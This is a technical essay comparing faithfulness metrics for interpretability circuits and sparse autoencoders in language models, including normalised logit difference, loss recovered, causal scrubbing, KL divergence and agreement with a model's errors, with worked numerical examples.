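The two scores also favour different methods. Mueller and colleagues found that uniform gradient sampling, which learns which edges to keep while preserving the model's behaviour, was competitive with the best methods on CMD but less so on CPR. They expected this, because the method doesn't look specifically for components that help. The best and worst attainable values are hard to work out for a realistic network, so *MIB* doesn't give them for either score, and neither score converts to a percentage.

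The areas mostly reflect large circuits because half of the horizontal axis lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, while circuits with at most 1% of the edges cover less than a hundredth of it. If a method's circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from 2% onwards, its CMD would be 0.014, close to the benchmark's best results of 0.00 and 0.01. If the circuits recovered nothing until they contained the whole model, the CMD would be 0.75, and randomly chosen edges score between 0.68 and 0.75. CMD can therefore separate a working method from chance, but it is a poor measure of circuits small enough for a person to study. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges.

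*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the organisers of a competition on finding circuits kept both scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because a method that correctly identifies strong negative components will put them into its small circuits, which lowers f and makes the method look worse.

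A small additive model supports this objection. Let four components contribute +2, +2, +2 and −3 to a logit difference of 3, with a floor of zero. A method that adds them in order of absolute size starts with the −3, and its circuits score −100%, −33%, 33% and 100%. A method that adds the −3 last gets 67%, 133%, 200% and 100%. The distances from 100% add up to 400 points for the first method, which ranked the components correctly, and 167 points for the second. Mueller and colleagues intended CMD to reward finding strong components of either sign, but in this case it favours the method that put the strongest component last.

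### Averaging before or after dividing

Papers also differ in when they average. Miller and colleagues set out the two options for the logit difference, where c is the circuit's value on a prompt and d is the full model's:

- ratio of means: mean(c) / mean(d)
- mean of ratios: mean(c / d)

Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% as a ratio of means, and the 2024 work by Marks and colleagues also averages before dividing. Even with only two prompts, this can give a very different result from averaging the per-prompt ratios.

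| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1 | 1,100% |
| Ratio of means | 2.05 | 2.05 | | 100% |
| Mean of ratios | | | | 587.5% |

The circuit is off by 1 on each prompt, but neither summary shows this. The ratio of means is perfect because the two errors cancel. The mean of ratios is very large because an error of 1 is ten times the full model's value on prompt 2.

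The ratio of means is a weighted average of the per-prompt scores, with each prompt weighted by the full model's logit difference. Prompt 1 has 97.6% of the weight and prompt 2 has 2.4%, and 0.976 × 75% plus 0.024 × 1,100% comes to 100%. The mean of ratios weights the two prompts equally. The choice between the two averages therefore depends on whether a prompt where the full model's logit difference is close to zero should count as much as one where it is large.

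Unlike the choice of baseline, the order of averaging can change which circuit looks better. Suppose another circuit has values of 2 and 0.1 on the same prompts. Its error is 2 on the first and 0 on the second, so its average error is 1, the same as the original circuit's. Its ratio of means is 51%, far worse than the original circuit's 100%. But its mean of ratios is 75%, much closer to 100% than the original circuit's 587.5%.

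The exact difference between the two summaries is

mean of ratios − ratio of means = −cov(d, c/d) / mean(d)

where cov is the covariance, which is negative when the per-prompt score tends to be higher on prompts with a smaller d. If the score is unrelated to the size of the full model's logit difference, the two summaries agree.

Miller and colleagues tried both orders on the IOI circuit, using the same kind of ablation as Wang and colleagues. The mean of ratios was substantially higher than the ratio of means. The formula above implies that the circuit's percentages were higher on prompts where GPT-2 small preferred the right name less strongly.

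Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with several outliers in the tens of thousands of percent and an interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, that reached 50 percentage points. Prompts that mention the repeated name first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", scored consistently higher than those that mention it second, and averaging them together hides this difference. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts.

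### Why single prompts get enormous scores

Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such outliers. They define a prompt's effect, Q, as the full model's metric on the clean prompt minus its metric on the corrupted prompt, and divide the circuit's effect by Q. An unfaithfulness of 20 therefore means a score of 2,100% or −1,900%.

Their main example is GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, with prompts in which a plural noun is followed by "from the" and another plural noun. In the corrupted version, the first noun is singular. They searched for a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each prompt, so a poor score couldn't come from fitting a circuit to other prompts. Most circuits had low unfaithfulness, but one prompt's circuit reached 20. With only 31 edges, that prompt's circuit had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, which rose to about 80 as they added more edges.

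Adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the model, so they think the low value at 31 edges may be misleading. A crude circuit can match the model's output on one prompt by coincidence but compute something quite different on others. To reduce this noise, they also calculate a "pessimistic" unfaithfulness, the worst value at a given size or any larger size they tested.

The evidence that small denominators inflate the percentages comes from two rank correlations across prompts. Pessimistic unfaithfulness was higher where |Q| was smaller, and the extreme values occurred where |Q| was close to zero. The unnormalised gap between circuit and model, however, tended to grow with |Q|. The prompts with extreme percentages were therefore not the ones on which the circuit's output was furthest from the model's.

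The correlation between unfaithfulness and |Q| is weak evidence by itself, because dividing any set of unrelated errors by |Q| would tend to produce it. The result for the unnormalised gap is more informative, since it could have shown that circuits fail worst on prompts with small effects. Arithmetic also supports the explanation. For this task, Wu and colleagues used a difference between two summed probabilities, which must lie between −1 and 1. The gap between circuit and model therefore can't exceed 2, so an unfaithfulness of 80 requires |Q| to be 0.025 or less, which means the full model's output barely changed between the clean and corrupted prompts.

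They repeated the analysis on subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, over a range of circuit sizes. The trends generally held, though many of the correlations weren't significant, partly because some templates had low unfaithfulness on every prompt. On greater-than, the unnormalised gap rose with |Q| and then fell, so for each template they dropped the prompts in the top 30% of the range of |Q| before computing the correlation. Dropping those prompts makes the positive correlation less convincing for this task, but it doesn't undermine their narrower claim that prompts with small effects don't usually have large gaps.

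A small denominator magnifies an error, but it doesn't explain why the error doesn't shrink in proportion to the effect. Wu and colleagues attribute this to what they call selective contribution scaling. They score each edge by its contribution to the change in output between the corrupted and the clean prompt. The most important edges contribute much more on prompts with a large effect than on prompts with a small one, but the many minor edges contribute only slightly more. A circuit of fixed size keeps the important edges and leaves out most of the minor ones, so it misses a larger share of the effect when the effect is small.

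For example, suppose that the edges in the circuit contribute 0.40 on one prompt and those outside it contribute 0.04. On another prompt the contributions are 0.04 and 0.03. The circuit misses 9% of the first effect and 43% of the second, although its absolute error is smaller on the second. This reproduces both correlations. But positive contributions alone can't produce an unfaithfulness of 20, because the circuit then can't miss more than 100% of the effect. If contributions add, values that extreme also require positive and negative contributions that almost cancel in the full model. Contributions of +0.30 and −0.29 leave an effect of 0.01, and a circuit that omits 0.05 of the negative part has an effect of 0.06, or 600% of the full model's.

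### Is variation between prompts a fault in the circuit?

Miller and colleagues regard high variance between prompts as a defect. They argue that if a circuit scores far above 100% on some prompts and below 0% on others, its good average comes partly from errors that cancel out. They recommend testing both the average case and the worst case. Wu and colleagues call the variation largely benign and recommend the ratio of means.

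Wu and colleagues' first reason for the ratio of means is that it matches how algorithms search for circuits. Most of these algorithms average each edge's score over the prompts. For gradient-based scores, this is equivalent to explaining the model's summed behaviour, which the ratio of means also evaluates. Wu and colleagues concede that the search could instead weight each prompt by 1/Q, which would fit the mean of ratios. The argument is also weak for circuits that people found by hand, such as the IOI circuit. A test that matches the search shows whether the search achieved its goal, but that goal may have been too lenient.

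The other reason is that averaging the ratios equally gives too much influence to prompts with a small |Q|, whose scores are poor mainly because the error is divided by a small number. In a ratio of means, an error of 0.5 counts the same whatever the size of the effect on that prompt. This is a good argument against the mean of ratios, but positive and negative errors can still cancel in a ratio of means, as they do in the two-prompt example. Wu and colleagues take the absolute value only after summing over the prompts, so their preferred measure gives that circuit an unfaithfulness of zero.

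Small denominators can explain the most extreme IOI outliers. On a prompt with the average logit difference of 3.56, a score of 20,000% would require a circuit logit difference of 712, whereas typical values are in single figures. If the full model's difference is 0.01, a circuit difference of 2 gives the same score. A search for the worst percentage would therefore mostly find prompts where the full model's logit difference is close to zero, so the worst-case test that Miller and colleagues recommend needs to use an unnormalised gap.

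A few extreme prompts barely affect the interquartile range, so it is harder to dismiss. For a prompt with an average logit difference, 50 percentage points correspond to 1.78 logits, enough to change the odds between the two names by a factor of about six. Some of this spread could come from moderate variation in the denominator, since an error of 1 logit is 50% of a logit difference of 2 but 20% of a difference of 5. Plotting the circuit's logit difference against the full model's for each prompt would separate this effect from variation in the circuit's error.

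Miller and colleagues also found a wide spread on the docstring task, where they measured the probability of the correct answer without normalising it, so small denominators can't explain the spread. But the full model's probability may also vary between prompts, and a perfect circuit's probability would vary with it. We would need the difference between the two probabilities on each prompt to tell whether the circuit caused the spread.

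Prompts with small effects can still matter, because when the full model's logit difference is near zero, a modest error in the circuit can change which answer gets the higher logit. If the model's logit difference is −0.1 and the circuit's is 0.9, the gap is only 1, but the model picks the wrong name and the circuit picks the right one. As the previous section described, the IOI circuit often disagrees with GPT-2 small in this way on the prompts that the model gets wrong. A ratio of means gives such prompts little weight, which is reasonable if the circuit is supposed to explain only how the model succeeds, but not if it is also supposed to explain the model's mistakes.

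On this evidence, Wu and colleagues are right about the huge percentages, and Miller and colleagues are right that a good average can hide errors on individual prompts. The mean absolute gap, mean(|c − d|), avoids both problems because it doesn't divide by small numbers and its errors can't cancel. It is 1 for the two-prompt circuit. Dividing it by the full model's mean logit difference of 2.05 gives an average error of 49%, compared with 0% from the ratio of means.

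Some researchers avoid weak effects by removing prompts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov did this for a task in which the model names the category of an object, such as "gems" for diamonds. GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so they kept only the 198 prompts on which its probability difference was at least 0.1. This filtering leaves fewer prompts with small effects, but the resulting score applies only to prompts that the model handles fairly well.

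Even a ratio of means is unstable if the full model's average effect is close to zero. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which is about misaligned behaviour rather than circuits, resamples its data to get an interval for the denominator and reports the ratio only if that interval excludes zero. It gives the denominator with each ratio, so readers can see whether a large percentage comes from a tiny baseline. GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name on the IOI task, so that task would pass this test easily, but a task that the model can barely do might fail it, and any percentage for its circuit would then be mostly noise.

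## What does loss recovered show, and what can it hide?

Loss recovered measures how well a circuit predicts real text. A language model's cross-entropy loss on one token is −log P(x), where x is the token that comes next, and researchers average it over many positions. An average loss of 3.0 nats means that the model gives the true next token a probability of about 5% (as a geometric mean), and 3.3 nats means 3.7%.

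The score is the normalisation from the previous section, with loss as the metric and usually an ablated model as the baseline:

loss recovered = (L(baseline) − L(circuit)) / (L(baseline) − L(full model))

Loss recovered works on any text because it doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison. It can therefore be used for behaviour that is hard to write down as a task.

### Causal scrubbing

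*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) used loss recovered to test explanations more detailed than a circuit. A circuit lists the components that matter, while a causal scrubbing hypothesis also specifies what each one computes. If a head detects only whether a sequence starts with "(", its output on one sequence that starts with "(" should be interchangeable with its output on any other that does, so the algorithm swaps them. It also replaces the activations of components that are unimportant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, all these swaps together should leave the average loss unchanged.

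The team first tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They claimed that three heads pass the important information to the output, and that two of them check the number of parentheses and the first symbol while the third checks the nesting depth. This claim and an account of how the first two heads get their information together recovered 88% of the loss. Replacing that account with one for the third head gave 84%, and including both accounts gave 72%. More specific claims allow more swaps, so any mistake in them lowers the percentage more.

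The other test, in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, used a two-layer model. Induction heads continue repeated patterns, so after "A B … A" they predict "B". An attention head compares a query with keys to determine which positions to attend to, then copies the values from those positions. In the standard account, an induction head's keys come from a head that attends to the previous token, while its queries and values come directly from the token embeddings. The claims about keys, queries and values recovered 79%, 51% and 90% of the loss when tested separately, but only 35% when tested together.

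Letting the heads use more information raised the loss recovered to 62%, then 76%, then 91%. The team settled on a final hypothesis that scored 86% because the 91% version left several first-layer heads intact and so explained less about them.

### How the baseline sets the percentage

Suppose the full model has a loss of 3.0 and the circuit has a loss of 3.3.

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
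|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 10 | 6.7 / 7.0 | 95.7% |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 1.7 / 2.0 | 85% |

The circuit is 0.3 nats worse than the model in both rows. Setting activations to zero can put a model in a state it never encountered in training, and its predictions may then be close to useless. Assigning equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8, so a baseline of 10 is little better than uniform guessing. Most of the scale then covers the difference between nearly useless predictions and mediocre ones.

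The parenthesis experiment used a worse baseline for 0%, the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the inputs. This loss was 4.30, compared with 0.0003 for the intact model. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that this is worse than a calibrated guess with no information, since a confident model incurs a large loss on every wrong answer. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a rule that ignored the input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57 and score 87%, above two of the three hypotheses.

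The hypotheses still have some value. The one that scored 88% had only slightly lower loss than this rule, but it classified about 87% of the strings correctly, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. Its errors added a lot to the loss because the model remained very confident when the swaps made it wrong.

Redwood shuffled the labels because it wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses. Someone with no idea could propose that inputs and outputs are unrelated, and the shuffled loss is the loss expected under that proposal. Redwood nevertheless calls the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" in the appendix and treats it as an aid for comparing losses.

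The induction experiment had a much narrower scale. Its 0% point was a loss of 0.213, measured with the induction heads' outputs taken from other text, and its 100% point was the intact model's loss of 0.160. The standard account's score of 35% therefore corresponds to a loss of about 0.195. If the 0% point had been a loss of 1.0, that same loss would have scored 96%.

### Sparse autoencoders and the cost of the last few per cent

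A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary, then reconstructs the activations from those features. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. Some build circuits from features instead of heads, as Marks and colleagues did.

To score an autoencoder, researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activations and put the resulting loss into the formula. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses zero ablation as the baseline, so an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) calls the same score a measure of faithfulness and says a high value shows that the autoencoder has captured the features most salient to the model's predictions.

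A circuit made of features can lose accuracy because the autoencoder reconstructs imperfectly and because the circuit leaves features out. Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.2 with the whole autoencoder in place, and 3.3 with only the circuit's features. With a baseline loss of 5, the circuit scores 85% if the original model counts as 100%, and 94% if the model with the autoencoder does. The second figure reflects only the effect of leaving features out, so it hides the loss caused by the autoencoder.

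Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) objected to the zero baseline in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, the running total of its components' outputs. Zeroing that total removes nearly everything the model has computed so far, so even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison. Their autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with it in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

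Both figures describe the same loss, and they are compatible because the differences between capable language models are small compared with the gap between a working model and a broken one. If that gap were 7 nats, the unrecovered 1.8% would be 0.13 nats, and developers may need much more compute to reduce loss by that amount.

Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure because it expresses the damage in terms of model quality. Calculating it requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute. Gao's team had such a series for GPT-4, but most researchers don't have one for the model they study.

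A simpler alternative is to report the increase in loss without dividing it by anything. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) and *Gemma Scope* (2024) both use this as their primary metric. *Gemma Scope* also gives a reason to distrust percentages when comparing different places in a model: mean-ablating the residual stream raises the loss far more than mean-ablating a single layer does. For example, a residual-stream autoencoder that adds 0.10 nats where ablation adds 7 would score 98.6%. An MLP autoencoder that adds 0.02 nats where ablation adds 0.05 would score only 60%, although it adds a fifth as much loss as the first.

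*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, still uses the zero baseline, as do *Aligned Training* (2026) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). *FaithfulSAE* (2025) instead reports the raw difference in loss on five datasets, and *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports KL divergence and the drop in top-1 accuracy. *C²R* (2026) reports a KL-based score alongside loss recovered.

*SAEBench* calls good reconstruction with few active features "necessary but not sufficient", and results in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) support this. The paper compared autoencoders trained on different amounts and selections of data, all for the small open model Gemma-2-2B. Two with equally small training budgets recovered 99.5% and 98.8% of the loss, but the second scored about a third lower (0.125 against 0.191) on a test of removing spurious correlations from a classifier.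 When loss recovered is close to 100%, the unrecovered share is easier to compare. Here it was 0.5% for the first autoencoder and 1.2% for the second, more than twice as much.

An accurate reconstruction can also use the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built synthetic data from known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested found only 7–9% of the true features but explained about 71% of the variance in the data. They measured variance rather than loss, but loss recovered is also calculated without checking which features were found. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) therefore treats whether better reconstruction leads to more complete circuits as an open question, and measures the two separately.

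### Matching the loss without matching the model

Loss measures how well the circuit predicts the text, while KL divergence measures how far its predictions are from the full model's. A circuit can therefore recover all of the loss while making quite different predictions from the model, if doing worse on some prompts is offset by doing better on others.

Suppose "tea" and "coffee" are the only plausible next words for two prompts. The actual next word is "tea" in the first and "coffee" in the second. The full model assigns "tea" a 90% probability on both prompts, while the circuit assigns "coffee" 90% on both.

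| | True next word | Full model's loss | Circuit's loss | KL from model to circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | "tea" | 0.105 | 2.303 | 1.76 |
| Prompt 2 | "coffee" | 2.303 | 0.105 | 1.76 |
| Average | | 1.204 | 1.204 | 1.76 |

The circuit recovers exactly 100% of the loss, whatever the baseline, but its top prediction is the opposite of the model's on every prompt. Comparing the circuit's loss with the model's on each prompt would reveal this, since the two always differ by 2.2 nats. It wouldn't reveal a circuit that gave the true word the same probability as the model but divided the rest differently among the other words.

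The circuit's extra loss on a token x is log(P(x)/Q(x)), with P for the full model and Q for the circuit as before. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity when x is drawn from P, so the increase in loss and the KL would agree on average on text sampled from the model. On real text, they differ to the extent that the model's probabilities are wrong. Here the model gives "tea" a probability of 90%, but "tea" comes up half the time, so the circuit's errors can cancel.

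Redwood considered comparing whole output distributions but decided against it, mainly because of noise, as the appendix explains. If part of a model's output is random, matching its full distribution would require explaining the randomness. Even a model with random, untrained weights would need explaining, though it does nothing interesting.

They illustrate this with superposition. A network often stores several features in the same neuron, and the features interfere with one another. A hypothesis can describe the features correctly and treat the interference as unexplained error. The test then replaces the interference on each prompt with interference from other inputs, which affects different prompts but does about as much harm overall. The average loss stays roughly the same, while KL rises because the individual predictions change. Loss is the more sensible metric if the aim is to explain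 why the model performs well.

A reader of the appendix objected that a hypothesis could recover the loss and still turn the model into a radically different function. In his example, a network computes sin(x) and is tested on data where the right answer is always 0, so a circuit that computes cos(x) has the same average squared error. One of the team replied that the metric should fit the question. Explaining why the network computes a sine calls for measuring the distance from sin(x), but a circuit that computes cos(x) explains the size of the network's error on this data as well as one that computes sin(x).

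He added that even a circuit that matches the model's outputs can miss some of its components. For example, if a model computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), a circuit with a single sine term reproduces the output exactly but misses the other two terms.

This is a fair defence of loss when the goal is to explain average performance. It is weaker when someone uses the score to claim that a circuit reproduces the model, because the average can't show whether a discrepancy is noise. In the example above, the model's preference for "tea" is the same on both prompts, which suggests that it is systematic and that a good circuit should reproduce it.

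The appendix also contains a case where a false hypothesis scores higher than the model. The task is to guess the last bit of a scrambled number. In easy mode, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. A model that can't unscramble numbers should guess in easy mode and decline in hard mode, for an average of 0.25 points if the modes are equally common. The false hypothesis claims that the model outputs the correct answer in hard mode. The test then replaces each hard input with one that should give the same output, and half the time this is an easy input on which the model happened to guess the right bit. These swaps introduce correct answers in hard mode, raising the average to about 2.6 points.

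An absurdly high score like this would look suspicious, but a smaller gain of the same kind could offset a real omission elsewhere and bring the total back to 100%. Redwood proposed letting an adversary add true details to the hypothesis to see whether the score moves, but had not worked out how to do this for hypotheses that divide the model up in incompatible ways.

### General text and narrow tasks

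The meaning of a loss recovered score depends on the text used to compute the average. Over general text, a high score is evidence that the circuit or autoencoder preserves most of the model's overall ability to predict words, but it is very little evidence about any one skill. Suppose one prediction in 10,000 depends on identifying an indirect object, and a circuit has lost this skill entirely, so its loss is 5 nats higher on those predictions but matches the model's everywhere else. The average loss rises by 0.0005 nats, and on a scale of 7 nats the circuit still scores above 99.99%.

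*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared reconstruction error and use the same number of features, yet each can preserve some target better than the other. The choice between them has to depend on which target matters.

A score on a narrow task has the opposite limitation. If a circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI sentences, that is evidence about how the model chooses between two names in sentences of that form. The circuit could have the same score and still predict ordinary prose very badly.

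The domain also matters between these extremes. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that autoencoders trained for a single domain recovered consistently more loss than the general-purpose ones from *Gemma Scope*. This result is evidence about that domain, and showing the same advantage on other text would require a separate test.

In its induction experiment, Redwood kept only positions in web text that follow certain tokens, chosen because repeating an earlier pattern often helps after them. The team didn't check whether it helped at each position. The average loss therefore includes positions where copying would be a mistake, so the hypothesis has to account for when the model uses induction as well as how.

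## Do published circuits stay faithful when another metric is used?

Few studies answer this question directly. Most papers on circuit evaluation change the ablation or the prompts but not the effect metric. In the best-known of them, Miller and colleagues (2024) mainly varied the ablation and kept the effect metric that each circuit's discoverers had used. The paper's title refers to faithfulness metrics, but they use that term for the whole scoring procedure, including the ablation, so their results are weaker evidence about effect metrics than the title suggests.

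### Two circuits scored in two ways

In an appendix, Miller and colleagues scored two circuits both by the share of correct answers and by the probability of the correct answer.

One was the docstring circuit. They ablated everything outside it, using either averages or values from a corrupted prompt. They ablated whole components or individual edges, with or without regard to the token positions that the circuit specifies. When they ablated edges, the circuit scored much better with averages than with corrupted values. They think its discoverers would have trusted it less if they had ablated edges with corrupted values, and more if they had used averages. Scores also depended heavily on whether the ablation was position-specific. Low scores with position-specific ablation suggest that parts of the circuit also matter at positions its description leaves out.

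These differences all come from the ablation. The second metric mainly exposed the wide variation between prompts described earlier.

The other circuit, from the open model Pythia-2.8B, recalls which sport an athlete plays. A typical prompt ends "Phil Simms plays the sport of", and the model's answer is whichever of football, baseball and basketball it scores highest. The corrupted prompt names an athlete from a different sport, such as Babe Ruth. When the researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with values from the corrupted prompt, the circuit got 0% of the answers right, and so did the fully ablated model. When they used average activations instead, the fully ablated model scored about 33%, as random guessing would.

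A circuit can carry information about the athlete and still score 0% accuracy, the same as a circuit that carries none. Babe Ruth's activations push the model towards "baseball", and the circuit's answer is counted as correct only if it fully overcomes that push. Suppose that the full model prefers "football" to "baseball" by 4 logits and the corrupted run prefers "baseball" by 4. A circuit that reduces the corrupted run's preference to 1 logit still answers incorrectly, so its accuracy is 0%. But it has closed 37.5% of the gap between the two runs, and if these were the only two candidates, the probability of "football" would have risen from 2% to 27%.

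Miller and colleagues add that the low score doesn't refute the original work on this circuit, whose authors wanted to find where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have found the full circuit.

### KL divergence on the worst prompts

A circuit can also look more or less faithful when the metric stays the same but the summary changes from an average to a worst case. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) made this change using KL divergence for the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits. They replaced activations outside each circuit with those from a corrupted prompt and measured the KL divergence from the full model to the circuit on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task.

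The table gives their results for matched pairs, in which the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one only in the details that matter for the task. In IOI, for example, only the names change, while the place and object stay the same.

| KL from full model to circuit | Greater-than | IOI | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.07 | 0.42 | 1.11 |
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.59 | 1.38 |
| 95th percentile | 0.20 | 1.65 | 3.29 |
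| 99th percentile | 0.33 | 2.49 | 4.57 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 8.83 | 9.97 |

The three circuits keep the same order in every row, so the worst case doesn't change which one looks best, but it makes the IOI circuit look much worse. If the full model were certain of the right name, a KL of 0.59 would mean the circuit gives that name a probability of 55%, while a KL of 8.83 would mean about 0.015%.

On the worst IOI prompts, the circuit would look unfaithful under the other metrics as well as under KL. In all ten of the worst matched examples that the paper lists, GPT-2 small ranks the right name first and the circuit ranks the repeated name first, so the circuit's answer is wrong and its logit difference has the wrong sign. The KL is above 5 in each example.

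The greater-than examples are less clear-cut. The six with the highest KL all have a start year of 1520. The full model's top answer is "30" and the circuit's is "21", and both are valid. On these prompts, the circuit passes a test that accepts any later year but fails one that requires the full model's top answer. The KL of about 0.6 is small compared with the worst values for the other two tasks.

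uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat a harsher test as their main result. They paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one, so the place and object could change as well. They argue that this is fair because the published account of the IOI circuit gives no role to places or objects. The mean KL rose to 5.15 for IOI, 3.91 for docstring and 2.09 for greater-than, which puts IOI below docstring. For greater-than, they report that the circuit and the model still had the same top answer in the ten worst pairs, even though the KL exceeded 5.

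The outputs listed for these unmatched pairs don't fit the KL divergences, which casts doubt on the apparent disagreement between KL and accuracy. One IOI pair has a KL of 13.35, yet the circuit's top answer is the right name, with a logit of 17.19 against 15.93 for the runner-up. Logits like these would normally give a KL of around 1. Even if every other token in the vocabulary tied for third place, the right name's term in the KL sum would stay below 10. Either one set of numbers is wrong or the two sets come from different runs, so the matched pairs are safer evidence.

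A sample can also miss the worst prompt, so its maximum only shows that the true worst case is at least that bad. High percentiles are easier to bound. By the paper's formula, 1,049 independent prompts are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability.

Seven of the ten examples where the IOI circuit matches the full model worst involve a kiss or a necklace, although the dataset has eight possible objects. This led uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso to suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

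### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

Zhang and colleagues scored the IOI circuit against GPT-2 small's own answers and found that the circuit nearly always agreed with the model when the model was right, but rarely when the model was wrong. A circuit agrees with the model on an error only if it gives the same wrong answer, which is a stricter requirement on tasks with more than two candidate answers.

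The usual scores can miss this. In an extreme case, a circuit might always prefer the correct name by exactly 3.56 logits, GPT-2 small's average. It would recover exactly 100% of the mean logit difference and agree with the model on every prompt the model gets right, but it would reproduce none of the model's errors.

The failure would barely raise an average KL either. If the model prefers the wrong name by 0.3 logits and only the two names are plausible, the KL on that prompt would be about 1.4. Errors make up 0.9% of the IOI prompts in the study's test pool, so they would add only about 0.012 to the average.

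Near-ties could explain part of the gap, since models tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and near-ties are easy to flip. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a correct prompt on which the model's top two answers were about equally close. On these pairs, the IOI circuit under mean ablation agreed with the model on 94.9% of the correct prompts and 14.8% of the errors. Near-ties therefore explain very little of the gap for this circuit, which tends to favor the correct answer even when the model doesn't.

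The explanation holds up better for larger models. The study also covers six settings from the *MIB* benchmark, which involve multiple-choice science questions and subtraction, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. On the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama-3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of the prompts the model got right and 54.9% of those it got wrong. When the researchers kept only the correct prompts with similarly close answers, agreement on them fell to 46.7%, below the rate for errors. Gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained at several circuit sizes for Gemma-2 2B on the easier questions.

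Circuits can get good summary scores and still reproduce the model's wrong answers much less often than its correct ones. For Gemma-2 2B on the harder questions, the circuits' area under the faithfulness curve was 1.00 and their average distance from the model was 0.05, which would normally count as close to perfect. However, the circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its wrong ones. The model gets 40% of these questions wrong, so its mistakes are a large part of the behaviour to explain.

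### What the missing errors reveal

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the IOI circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors because it lacks some parts of the model. They searched for attention heads to add at particular positions, rewarding additions that reproduced errors and penalising those that made the circuit worse on prompts the model answers correctly. The final extension added 63 head-position pairs. On new prompts, it raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correctly answered prompts by 0.41 percentage points.

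A circuit could reproduce more errors simply by favouring the repeated name more often, so the team tested this by adding a constant to that name's logit. When the constant worsened results on correct prompts by the same amount as the added heads did, it reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. The best random extension with the same structure reproduced 41.3%. The added heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

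Some of that information comes from the object. In the extended circuit, the researchers replaced what the added heads had read at the object's position with what they would have read if the object had been "snack". Adding those heads had made the circuit reproduce the model's errors on 137 more prompts, and the replacement restored the right name on 107 of them. This fits the earlier suspicion that components outside the published circuit respond to words such as "kiss", though the experiment doesn't identify which property of the object matters.

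These results support using error agreement as an additional test. It isn't sufficient on its own, as Zhang and colleagues say, because a circuit could give the same wrong answer as the full model for a different reason.

### Metric or ablation: which matters more?

The same study scored four docstring circuits by normalised logit difference and by agreement with the model. ACDC found two of them, and EAP-IG, a gradient-based search method, found a third. The last column weights the two agreement figures by how often the model is right (65%) and wrong (35%).

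| Docstring circuit, mean ablation | Logit difference | Agreement, model right | Agreement, model wrong | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by hand, 8 heads | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% | 62.5% |
| ACDC, 52 edges | 0.990 | 74.8% | 37.2% | 61.5% |
| ACDC, 129 edges | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% | 62.6% |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% | 66.9% |

The EAP-IG circuit scores worst of the four on logit difference but best on overall agreement. The first two circuits are almost perfect on logit difference. A researcher who required a logit-difference score of at least 0.85 would reject the circuit that gives the model's answer most often.

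The conflict mostly disappears when the ablation uses values from corrupted prompts instead of averages. The published circuit then has the lowest logit difference (0.765) and the lowest overall agreement (44%). The 129-edge ACDC circuit has the highest logit difference (0.918) and ties with the EAP-IG circuit for the highest agreement (66%). Whether the two metrics conflict can therefore depend on the ablation, even for the same circuits and prompts.

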